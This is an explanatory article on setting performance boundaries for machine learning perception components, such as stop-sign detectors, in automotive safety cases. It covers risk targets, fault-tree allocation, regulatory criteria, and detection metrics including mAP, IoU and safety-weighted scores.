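# Performance Boundaries for Machine Learning Components in Safety Cases

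## What a performance boundary is and what it does in a safety case

A performance boundary is a stated limit on the behaviour of a machine learning component, or on the conditions in which it works, that separates acceptable from unacceptable operation. The component is the learned model together with the processing before and after it. In a car, for instance, it may be the software that finds road signs in camera images and passes the result to the part of the system that brakes and steers. Engineers can reduce such a component's errors but cannot eliminate them, so somebody has to decide, before the car goes on sale, how many errors are tolerable, on which roads and in what weather.

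That decision becomes part of a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Standards and regulations in nuclear energy, air traffic control and medical devices already require safety cases.

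The argument starts from a claim, such as "the stop-sign detector meets its safety requirements on the roads where this car will drive". The context specifies the car, camera and roads that the claim covers. An assumption is a statement the argument relies on without proving. Here the main assumption is that the engineers who analysed the hazards of the whole vehicle gave the detector the right requirements. A justification gives the reason for a choice, for example why images from one make of camera are good enough to test a detector that will use another. The evidence is mostly test results and development records. The writer of the case breaks each large claim into smaller ones until the evidence can support them directly.

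A performance boundary can enter this structure as one of the smaller claims ("the detector finds at least this share of signs") or as context ("in daylight, on these roads"). Either way, it needs a justification, and an accuracy figure alone is not enough. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) separates claims about safety from claims about performance or reliability because safety is "inherently context-sensitive". For example, a model that screens X-rays for cancer poses less risk if an independent clinician checks every result than if nobody does, even though its error rate is the same. Similarly, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is far more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph, although each counts as one error.

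The rest of the system can also make up for a weak component, so whether a given accuracy is safe depends on the system around the component. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector with a required accuracy of 80% on a single image, in a car that acts on the majority result over a series of images. If the errors were independent, a majority of five images would be right about 94% of the time. If the detector tends to miss the same pedestrian in image after image, the gain shrinks, and in the worst case it disappears.

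### Hits, misses and false alarms

An object detector scores each possible object in an image and reports only those that score above a set value, called the decision threshold. In an invented example, a test drive passes 200 stop signs, and engineers run the same model on the recording at two thresholds.

| Decision threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
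| 0.3 | 196 | 4 | 49 | 98% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 180 | 20 | 9 | 90% | 95% |

A hit is a real sign that the detector reports, a miss is a real sign that it fails to report, and a false alarm is a report where there is no sign. Recall, the share of real signs that the detector finds, is hits divided by hits plus misses. Precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is hits divided by hits plus false alarms. Raising the decision threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 removes 40 false alarms and adds 16 misses without changing the model.

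Which row is better depends on the vehicle. After a miss, the car may drive into a junction at speed. A false alarm may make it brake for no reason, and the car behind may run into it. A designer who can check the detector's reports against the car's position on a map may be able to accept the 49 false alarms, but the same number could be too many without a map.

Precision also depends on the road. On a route with a tenth as many stop signs but just as many trees and advertising boards, the detector at the higher threshold would find 18 of 20 signs and still raise about 9 false alarms, so recall would stay at 90% while precision fell from 95% to 67%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead even more. If one image in a thousand contains a stop sign, a detector that never reports a sign is right 99.9% of the time.

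### Three boundaries that are easy to confuse

People use the word "threshold" for several limits in the same system. The decision threshold is a setting inside the component. The acceptance threshold, the operational design domain and the monitor threshold are boundaries in the sense defined above. The acceptance threshold divides versions of a model, the operational design domain divides driving conditions, and the monitor threshold divides moments on the road. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide from the British standards body BSI, contains a worked example with all three boundaries for a single stop-sign detector.

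The acceptance threshold is the value of a performance measure that a component must reach before release. In Hawkins's example, one requirement is that the component correctly detects the stop sign in 95% of the video frames where one is within 80 metres on the car's path. Developers train many candidate models, test each one and discard those that fall short. Meeting the threshold shows only that a candidate is acceptable for release. The threshold applies to performance over a whole set of test images, so a model that passes will still miss some signs, and it may do much worse than its average in heavy rain.

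The second boundary is therefore set on the conditions of use. The operational design domain is the set of conditions (place, weather, light, speed, traffic) in which a system is designed to operate. For the stop-sign detector, Hawkins lists ranges of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and how much of a sign may be hidden or damaged. The acceptance threshold helps to locate this boundary. In the example, engineers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to test images, and the chosen model keeps its required score up to a haze level of 0.5 but not beyond it. If the fog on the intended roads stays below that level, it can remain inside the domain. Otherwise, the designers must improve the detector, add another sensor or exclude dense fog. If they exclude dense fog, a car driving in it is in an unacceptable state even if it reads every sign correctly.

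A car on the road needs a way to detect that it has left these conditions. The monitor threshold is the value of a signal, measured during operation, at which the system stops relying on the component. In the BSI example, a processing step ahead of the detector can reject images that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. Hawkins and colleagues describe a simpler version, in which a self-driving car measures the light level and hands control back to a human driver when the level drops below a set value. Handing over, slowing and stopping are forms of fallback, the action a system takes when it no longer relies on the component.

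The monitored signal is always a substitute. A car on the road does not have the correct answer for each image, so it cannot measure its own misses and measures darkness, noise or the model's confidence instead. These substitutes also err. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) considers systems that use a learned component to recognise whether they are still inside their operational design domain, for instance by looking for fog in the camera image. This component has misses and false alarms of its own, so it in effect needs its own acceptance threshold, and its designers must choose a setting that catches essentially all departures from the domain without an unacceptable number of false alarms.

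A system can be inside one of the three boundaries and outside another. A car on an approved road on a clear day is inside its operational design domain, but mud on the lens should trip the monitor. If fog thickens slowly, the car may leave the domain some time before the monitor trips. A model that passed its release test by a wide margin may be in use on roads for which no one tested it.

Each boundary also has undetermined states, in which the evidence is not enough to determine whether the component is on the right side. Suppose a detector is required to find the sign in 95% of images. If it finds the sign in 96 of 100 independent test images, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 99%, so it may or may not meet the requirement. In the BSI example, the developers have too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. Until somebody shows that synthetic rain affects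 the detector as real rain does, performance in heavy rain remains partly undetermined. If a safety case treats undetermined states as acceptable by default, its claims are stronger than its evidence supports.

### Why learned components need boundaries

Conventional safety-critical software rarely comes with an acceptable error rate. Engineers specify what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code, review and analyse the code, and test it against the specification. Where a failure could do more harm, standards require stricter development, such as more thorough testing and more independent review. They do not set a percentage of braking commands that the program may get wrong. An error is a departure from the specification, and an engineer who finds one can usually trace it to particular lines of code and correct them.

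A learned component has no such document. According to the National Academies, its specification is a set of training examples. No one can collect an example of every image a camera might produce, so this specification is always incomplete, and safety depends on the assumption that the model responds sensibly to inputs that lie between its examples. Written requirements only partly help, because there is what Hawkins and colleagues call a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they manage to state. A human driver told to "watch for pedestrians at the crossing" fills in the details from experience. For a detector, someone has to turn that instruction into a measurable condition, for example that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole person. Developers often rely on the data instead of stating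 such conditions. This works tolerably for common cases but badly for rare ones, which matter most for accidents.

Learned components differ from ordinary software partly in degree. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that writing requirements for a learned component is similar to writing them for complex avionics or infusion pumps, where specifications also have gaps. The gaps are wider with machine learning because more of the judgement passes from an accountable person to the machine.

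Some of a learned component's errors come from the scene, such as a distant sign in fog that may be illegible to any observer. Others come from training. Training data have gaps and wrong labels, and training tends to favour common cases over rare ones. A model may also rely on an accidental pattern. The National Academies cite a system that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Mathematical proof helps only a little, because current methods cover only narrow classes of change to an image and do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore relies on testing, which yields an error rate for the learned component, and someone must decide what rate is low enough. The National Academies treat that choice as a trade-off among the cost of collecting more data, the errors that remain, and the cost of catching those errors elsewhere in the system.

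An error rate measured in testing holds only for conditions like those in the test. The National Academies conclude that engineers cannot check some of the assumptions behind it before deployment, above all the assumption that the data vary in every way that will matter on the road. A boundary set before release is therefore partly a prediction.

### ISO 21448, AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

Road-vehicle standards first addressed hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error, in the ISO 26262 series. A detector that overlooks a stop sign in low sun may not be malfunctioning in that sense. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers this case as one of functional insufficiencies, meaning inadequacies in the specification or in the system's performance. ISO issued a provisional version in January 2019. The 2022 edition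 remains in force while ISO prepares its replacement, and ISO opened the study of a working draft on 3 July 2026.

AMLAS, which the University of York published in February 2021, is not specific to one industry. It has six stages, from scoping the argument to deploying the model, each with a reusable argument pattern. Paterson and colleagues published the journal version in 2025, and York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy still offers the method as guidance on its page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and reward.

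ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard, and it will probably not stay in that form for long. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026 and has abandoned two preliminary projects for successors of the same kind. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for full international standards: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Part 2*, on general requirements, which later parts can refine for particular methods such as machine learning. ISO has also been working since June 2026 on a separate technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

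Neither AMLAS nor ISO/PAS 8800 specifies how well a stop-sign detector must perform. According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 does not set detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk because AI applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Each project must therefore make its own argument. Both documents also leave hazard analysis to the engineers of the whole system, and AMLAS takes as an input the acceptable level of risk, which domain experts or regulators must provide.

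## Setting the risk target for the whole system

AMLAS takes as an input the acceptable level of risk for the whole vehicle or aircraft. This risk target is the highest rate or probability of a harmful event that a regulator or manufacturer accepts. Every component threshold depends on it. If the target becomes ten times stricter and the design stays the same, a detector's permitted failure rate falls by about a factor of ten. Testing cannot determine the target, because it is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable in return for what the system does.

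### Fixed limits, comparisons and practicable reduction

Civil aviation sets a maximum probability for each failure according to its severity. Under the guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies to large aeroplanes, a minor failure condition, such as one that slightly adds to the crew's work, may occur about once in 1,000 flight hours, or 10⁻³ per flight hour. The limit is 10⁻⁵ for a major condition, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one, which usually means the loss of the aircraft. The target for a system that reads runway signs is therefore 100 times stricter if engineers classify its failure as major rather than minor.

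Many industrial safety standards also contain fixed targets. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) traces these targets to the principle of minimum endogenous mortality, under which a technical system may add only an insignificant amount to the risk of death that people already face.

For road vehicles, the usual comparison is with the person who would otherwise drive, either an average driver or a careful and competent one. Average accident rates include crashes by drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a system can beat the average and still crash where an attentive driver would not.

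The positive risk balance criterion compares total harm with and without the system. A hypothetical fleet that prevents 100 deaths but causes 40 of a new kind would meet it, even if the 40 people killed had been at little risk before.

Under the principle that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), designers keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost too much for the risk it removes. This end point is not fixed, because a level of risk that was once acceptable may become unacceptable as technology improves and safety measures become cheaper.

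### What regulators require

EU law gives a numerical risk target for fully automated vehicles but does not make it binding. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the rules for approving these vehicles' driving systems, requires the vehicles to be free of unreasonable safety risks compared with similar transport services. The manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the art. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an "indicative" criterion for bringing a system to market, but manufacturers may use another measure if they show that it leads to no unreasonable risk.

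At a rate of one death in ten million hours, a fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each in service for 3,000 hours a year, would cause a little less than one death every two years. The choice of unit matters because the same hourly rate is 2 deaths per billion kilometres for a car that averages 50 km/h, but nearly 7 for a shuttle that averages 15 km/h. The shuttle can therefore meet the hourly figure and still be more than three times as dangerous as the car over the same journey.

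The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published voluntary guidance on these criteria. The JRC points out that the footnote's 10⁻⁷ figure comes from aggregate accident data and leaves out the performance of careful drivers, which manufacturers should consider under the regulation where data exist. A manufacturer that meets the figure may therefore still need to take careful drivers' performance into account. The JRC also suggests tightening the criteria over time, and notes that the public tolerates crashes by automated vehicles less readily than crashes by conventional ones.

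The EU rules set firm numerical requirements for particular manoeuvres. At speeds of up to 60 km/h in towns and on rural roads, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The risk target covers the remaining risk, which comes mostly from rare conditions that nobody specified or in which the system falls short of its specification.

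*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change the footnote. It added requirements for automated valet parking, as a step towards removing the approval limit of 1,500 such vehicles a year per type. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the valet parking tests.

The European Transport Safety Council objected to the draft EU rules, arguing that regulators should set acceptable safety levels and manufacturers should demonstrate that they meet them. The approval authority must accept the remaining risk before it grants approval, but two manufacturers can propose different criteria for similar vehicles, and the law contains no rule for choosing between them.

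The United Nations rules set no numerical risk target for the whole system. According to UN News (2026), they require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems throughout the life of an automated driving system. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the central principle as freedom from unreasonable risk, with safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria (session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

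One of the two UN texts is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other is a Global Technical Regulation that can also serve countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Delegates voted on both in June 2026, but the first, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that are party to the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027.

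The United Kingdom combines two kinds of target. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer overall. The Act does not set a rate for either aim.

EASA sets numerical safety targets for aircraft systems but no general error rate for learned components. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning starts from the usual safety assessment, in which the severity of a failure determines the target. The applicant then chooses performance measures for the learned component and shows that the values are good enough. In November 2025, EASA published more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI for consultation.

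### Two lines of argument

Kläs and colleagues split the safety case near the top into two lines of argument. The first shows, at a stated level of confidence, that the component meets a quantitative target. The second shows that its developers have reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable. They use both because a manufacturer can meet a numerical target while ignoring cheap improvements, or make every affordable improvement and still have a dangerous product.

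Suppose the best available stop-sign detector misses one sign in 200 and no affordable measure would improve it. Its developers have satisfied ALARP, but a car that relied on this detector alone would regularly drive through junctions without stopping. The quantitative argument fails, so the designers have to add something else to the car or give up the application.

ALARP matters most when the target is easy to reach. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a warning device for a hazard so small that people have always accepted it without a warning. Even a device that often fails to warn is better than none, so its target can be loose. If the target were the only requirement, developers could stop as soon as they met it, even if a better device would cost almost nothing.

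The two lines also need different evidence. Careful design and analysis remove faults, which supports the claim that risk is as low as practicable, but they do not show how often the remaining faults will cause failures. That evidence has to come from testing and operation, together with a specification of where and how the component will be used. The ALARP line depends more on judgement, since what is practicable varies with the technology and with how much added cost is acceptable for the product.

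### Dividing the target with a fault tree

The target applies to the whole vehicle. To divide it among the parts, engineers use a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a harmful event and works down through the failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the event, their probabilities add, as long as those probabilities are small. If the event requires several failures at once, their probabilities multiply, provided the failures are independent.

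Safety standards do not normally assign such probabilities to software, because software fails systematically, meaning that an input that makes it fail once will make it fail every time it is in the same state. Kläs and colleagues reply that the inputs that trigger a fault still occur with some frequency, which engineers can estimate. They think this approach is especially reasonable for learned components, because good estimation methods exist for them.

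As an example, a driverless shuttle passes two stop signs an hour and has both a camera and a map of known signs. It runs a stop sign only if both fail to report it, or if at least one reports it and the shuttle still fails to stop. All the numbers below are invented except the top one, which is the EU's indicative figure.

| Event | How the limit follows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal collision from any cause | Target for the whole shuttle | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
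| Fatal collision after running a stop sign | One tenth of the target | 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Shuttle runs a stop sign | 2 signs an hour; 1 in 100 such errors causes a collision, and 1 in 100 collisions kills someone | 5 × 10⁻⁵ per sign |
| Shuttle knows of the sign but does not stop | Share given to brakes and control | 1 × 10⁻⁵ per sign |
| Neither camera nor map reports the sign | The rest of the limit for running a sign | 4 × 10⁻⁵ per sign |
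| Map lacks the sign | Estimated from map checks | 1 × 10⁻² per sign |
| Camera misses the sign | 4 × 10⁻⁵ divided by 1 × 10⁻² | 4 × 10⁻³ per sign |

The camera may therefore miss 4 signs in 1,000, a recall of 99.6% measured over whole approaches to a sign rather than single images. Because the map is wrong for 1 sign in 100, this limit is 100 times looser than the 4 in 100,000 that would apply without a map.

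The size of this benefit depends on how independent the map's and camera's failures are. A road crew may put up a temporary sign that is missing from the map and also dirty or half hidden. If the map lacks 5% of the signs that the camera misses, instead of 1%, the camera's limit tightens to 8 in 10,000. The JRC accepts splitting a target this way when the system's architecture gives reason to think the weaknesses are partly independent, and when harm requires all of them at once.

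The unit changes partway down the table, from an hourly rate to a probability per sign. Kläs and colleagues explain that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, uses a failure rate for functions that work continuously, such as collision avoidance, and a probability of failure for functions that work on demand. Converting between them requires an estimate of how often the demand occurs. If the shuttle moved to a route with 20 stop signs an hour, the target would allow it to run only 5 signs in a million. The table already allots more than that to the brakes and control alone, so even a perfect camera would not meet the target.

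Kläs and colleagues use a similar example, with an illustrative target of 0.002 for a component that recognises stop signs. A miss counts only if the component gives no warning that it may be wrong, since the rest of the vehicle can respond to a warning. They also set aside part of the target for failures outside the operational design domain, for instance when a car approved for German roads is driven in France. Because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the domain, Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. If 0.05% of uses fall outside, the limit for failures inside drops from 0.002 to about 0.0015.

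### Averages, human baselines and the choice of shares

A single rate for the whole vehicle can hide who bears the risk. For example, a shuttle might spend 90% of its hours in daylight, at 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, and 10% at night, at 5 × 10⁻⁷. Its average would be 0.95 × 10⁻⁷, within the EU's indicative figure, but people who walk near it at night would face ten times the risk of those who walk near it by day.

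At the component level, Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes an acceptance criterion as a conditional probability, which in simplified notation is P(G | A) ≥ AC. When the assumptions about operating conditions (A) hold, the component must keep its guarantees (G) with a probability of at least AC. Each condition is weighted by how often it occurs, so good results in common conditions can outweigh bad ones in rare conditions. Nobody knows these weights exactly for real roads, and Burton concludes that any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in operation.

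Designers can respond by limiting how failures are distributed. Burton's examples are a maximum number of errors in a row and an equal spread of errors across input classes. The EU rules for pedestrians are similar, since good results elsewhere cannot make up for hitting someone who crosses in plain view. They also forbid ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside it. These measures limit the unfairness an average allows, but somebody still has to decide how uneven the risk may be.

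Human baselines are hard to measure. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies in the United States, supported the Global Technical Regulation but criticised its requirement that a system perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The draft does not define that baseline or specify how to demonstrate equivalence, and the Alliance would prefer measurable criteria for specific scenarios. Accident records are of limited help. According to the JRC, they are difficult to match to the conditions in which a particular system will drive, databases record severity in different ways, and data on the worst crashes are scarce.

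The draft UN guidance treats the careful driver as a general concept rather than a statistic. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers must explain how they apply the concept. They may compare the system with a reference driver, set criteria for its behaviour, or do both, and the guidance does not favour any one approach. This makes the requirement usable before good data exist, but it does not really answer the Alliance, because each manufacturer still chooses its own baseline. The matter remains open, and GlobalAutoRegs lists careful-driver assessments on the agenda for the UN working group's meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

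The allocation is also partly a choice. The facts about roads and cameras don't determine that stop signs should receive one tenth of the shuttle's target. If the manufacturer gave them a fifth and kept the other shares in the table the same, the camera would be allowed to miss 9 signs in 1,000 instead of 4. A manufacturer could even measure its detector's performance first and then choose a share to fit.

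The fixed total limits this freedom, because a larger share for stop signs leaves less for pedestrians, brakes and everything else. A written fault tree also lets an assessor see each share and ask for the reason behind it. The ALARP argument helps too, because developers with a generous share must still improve a detector when they can do so cheaply. The estimates in the tree need the same scrutiny as the shares. If one collision in ten kills someone, rather than one in 100, the shuttle may run only 5 stop signs in a million, and the table again allots more than that to the brakes and control alone.

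## Choosing which errors count and how to measure them

The fault tree for the shuttle allows its camera to miss 4 stop signs in 1,000. Engineers have to define a miss before they can test a detector against that limit. The detector might report a sign in only half of the camera's images, first report it when the shuttle is 10 metres away, or place it on a side road. Whether the shuttle then stops depends on its speed, its brakes and the software that acts on the reports. Engineers therefore start from the hazard, here a shuttle entering a junction without stopping, and work back to the detector outputs that could cause it.

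### How a component's output becomes dangerous

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, use "hazard contribution mode" for a way a learned component's output can move the whole system into a dangerous state. They distinguish four modes by whether the output is accurate and whether validation led developers to expect that kind of performance. The examples in the table are theirs.

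| | Accurate output | Output with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A detector correctly locates old lane markings that no longer apply because of roadworks, and the car leaves its lane | Sensor errors make the lane edge seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts over it |
| Unexpected | A drone banks left to avoid an oncoming aircraft, which is often a good move, but the rules of the air require both to bank right | A detector with good average scores misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

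An accurate output can be dangerous because accuracy only measures agreement with a label or a reward. In the roadworks example, the distance estimates are correct, and an ordinary accuracy test would find no error. Smith and colleagues therefore separate the limit on accuracy from a safety threshold, beyond which the output becomes dangerous. A detector that places a stop sign 2 metres too close is inaccurate, but the car just stops early. If the detector places the sign 2 metres to the side, it could assign the sign to the wrong lane. Smith and colleagues assume that engineers can derive the safety threshold from limits on the whole system, but they do not show how.

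The modes also need different evidence. Testing can measure the rate of expected errors. For accurate but dangerous outputs, engineers need a list of the conditions that create the danger, and test data that include those conditions. Unexpected behaviour has no measured rate, so Smith and colleagues rely more on monitoring and backup systems to deal with it.

### Three requirements for a stop-sign detector

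In the AMLAS example, Paterson and colleagues start with an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which might come from a comparison with a careful and competent driver. They divide this by the number of stop signs the car passes in that distance to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. If the limit were 2 misses per 1,000 miles and the car passed 500 signs, that probability would be 4 in 1,000, the same as for the shuttle.

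The detector, however, produces an output for every video frame. A car travelling at 50 km/h with a 20-frames-per-second camera records about 115 frames over the last 80 metres before a sign. The system's designers decide how many of these frames must contain a detection before the car brakes. They also choose the 80-metre distance, based on the car's top speed and its worst braking performance. At a comfortable deceleration of 2 m/s², a car needs 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h, which leaves 32 metres for detecting the sign. From 80 km/h it would need 123 metres, so 80 metres would not be enough.

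Paterson and colleagues set three requirements for the detector. It must correctly report a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres. It must report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. It must also place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position, because a car on a motorway might otherwise brake for a sign that applies only to the exit. The numbers are illustrative, and neither AMLAS nor the BSI guide shows how they were calculated.

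### Wording and denominators

The 95% requirement can be read in two ways. If it applies to the pooled frames from all signs, the detector may fail in 115 of the 2,300 frames from 20 approaches. Those 115 failures could be every frame of one approach, in which case the detector never reports that sign. Missing one sign in twenty is a rate of 50 in 1,000, more than twelve times the limit of 4 in 1,000. If the 95% applies to each sign separately, the detector may fail in only 5 frames of any approach. Paterson and colleagues write "any stop sign", which favours the stricter reading. Hawkins writes "stop signs" in the BSI version, which fits the pooled reading at least as well.

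Pooling also lets easy frames outweigh hard ones. A car that waits in a queue beside a sign for 10 seconds records 200 close-up frames of it, more than during the whole approach. A detector can do well on these frames and still report signs too late for the car to brake. Testers must also decide whether to count frames in which a parked lorry hides the sign. Counting them records misses that no camera could avoid, but excluding them means the requirement no longer covers a real cause of accidents.

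A requirement closer to the hazard would count approaches instead of frames. It might require the detector, on 99.6% of approaches, to report the sign in 8 of 10 consecutive frames before the car is 50 metres away. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe two similar measures for software that tracks objects through a video: the share of objects tracked for more than 80% of their time in view, and the share tracked for less than 20%. The second would reveal the one sign in twenty that a pooled average hides.

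The false-detection requirement has a worse problem, because Hawkins's wording of it is ambiguous. In AMLAS, the probability of reporting a non-existent sign "shall be less than 1% in each frame". In Hawkins's version, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" when there is no sign. He probably means that the probability of not detecting a sign must exceed 99%, which is equivalent to the AMLAS requirement. But the sentence can also be read as forbidding only a false-detection rate above 99%, in which case a detector that reported non-existent signs in half of all frames would pass. An engineer might also take "probability" to mean the detector's confidence score and accept any false detection with a score of up to 0.99.

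Even under the clear version, how often the car brakes for nothing depends on how the errors are spread over time. At 20 frames a second, an error in 1% of frames gives 720 false detections an hour. If the errors are independent and the car acts on the majority in each group of five frames, it will respond to a sign that isn't there about once in seven hours. If the errors come in runs of 20 frames, it will respond to 36 such signs an hour, each lasting one second.

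### Does a mean average precision of 0.90 meet the requirements?

Both documents then translate the three requirements into one for the model, which is that its mean average precision in detecting stop signs must be at least 0.90. To calculate this measure, testers first compare the box the detector draws around a sign with the correct box. They divide the area the boxes share by the total area the two cover, which gives the intersection over union (IoU). The IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A detection counts as correct if its IoU reaches a set value, often 0.5.

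Testers then lower the decision threshold step by step. Recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision P against recall R:

AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all object classes. Some benchmarks also average over IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95, which lowers the result. The stop-sign requirement covers a single class, so there are no classes to average over. Neither document specifies an IoU limit, so the same detector could pass at a limit of 0.5 and fail under the stricter average.

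Whatever the limit, an AP of 0.90 does not guarantee that any of the three requirements is met. For example, a detector might find 90% of signs with no false alarms but miss the rest at every setting. Its AP would be 0.90, but its recall would be 90%, below the required 95%.

A detector with a high AP can also fail the false-detection requirement. Suppose the test set has 1,000 frames with a sign and 1,000 without, and the detector's precision is 95% at every setting, so its AP is 0.95. At the setting where it finds 950 signs, it also raises 50 false alarms. If these all fall in the empty frames, the false-detection rate there is 5%, five times the limit. AP also depends on how common signs are in the test images, because precision does.

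The position requirement fails because IoU measures overlap in the image, not distance on the road. Bloomfield and colleagues show that a box 41% too large in both dimensions has the same IoU, 0.5, as a box of the right size displaced by 18% in both. For a sign 75 cm wide, that displacement is about 14 cm in each direction. But if the car estimates distance from the sign's apparent size, the oversized box makes a sign 80 metres away appear to be 57 metres away. Even with an IoU of 0.9, an oversized box can make a sign appear 4 metres too close at 80 metres and 1 metre too close at 20 metres.

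Hawkins and Paterson et al. both accept that the 0.90 figure needs a justification. They propose calculating distances from video images and showing that a box whose IoU is too low for the mAP requirement also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. The safety case needs to show that the requirement rejects every box that breaks the limit, but this check would show only the converse, that every rejected box breaks the limit.

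The measure is still useful for comparing models. Hawkins's example has many candidates, and a single score makes it practical to rank them and see how each degrades in haze. But Bloomfield and colleagues point out that average precision gives little information about absolute performance in a particular configuration. The car will use only one decision threshold, and developers can measure recall, false detections per frame and position error directly at that threshold, so they have little reason to rely on mAP for the final decision.

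### Weighting errors by danger

Recall counts every missed object once, whether it is a pedestrian in front of the car or one on a distant pavement. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure the difference by the braking needed to avoid a collision. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

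a = v² / (2(d − vt))

where v is the speed at which the car approaches the object, d is the distance and t is the reaction time. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h must brake at 2.7 m/s² for a pedestrian standing in its path 40 metres ahead. At 15 metres it must brake at 8.9 m/s², close to the physical limit of about 10. A pedestrian who stays on the pavement requires no braking at all.

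An average score can hide a single safety-critical miss. In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) simulated a car approaching a junction with a detector that missed a vehicle on a collision course. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93, but their own safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the vehicles converged. The safety score weights each missed object by how critical it is and how severe a collision would be, and gives extra weight to the worst case. They chose this scene to illustrate the difference and used a statistical model in place of a real detector. They report that performance and safety scores agree in most scenes.

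Earlier weightings were simpler. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) includes a version of average precision that weights detections by the inverse of their distance from the car. Distance alone can mislead, since a parked car 5 metres to the side may matter less than a stationary lorry 50 metres ahead. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) also weights objects by whether they are on a collision course with the car and how soon they would hit it, and uses the weights to calculate separate versions of recall and precision.

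There is some evidence that safety-weighted detection scores predict collisions better than standard ones. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared several detection scores with the collision rate in simulated driving. The correlation was 0.70 for mAP and 0.93 for a score that penalises boxes placed farther away than the real object. They also trained a driving model to give more weight to the side of each object nearest the car. Its collision rate on a standard set of recorded drives fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its usual detection score also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a developer selecting models by that score would have kept the one with more collisions.

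False alarms need a different measure because the harm they do grows for as long as the system detects the phantom, an object that isn't there. Kaul and colleagues multiply the duration of each phantom by the average braking it would cause to get the speed lost. On one public dataset, the first of two systems produced 36,239 phantom cars and the second 40,172. The first still had the larger total loss, 60,242 m/s against 39,955 m/s, because its phantoms lasted longer. On another dataset the order was reversed. Across the systems and datasets, 65% to 93% of all errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error.

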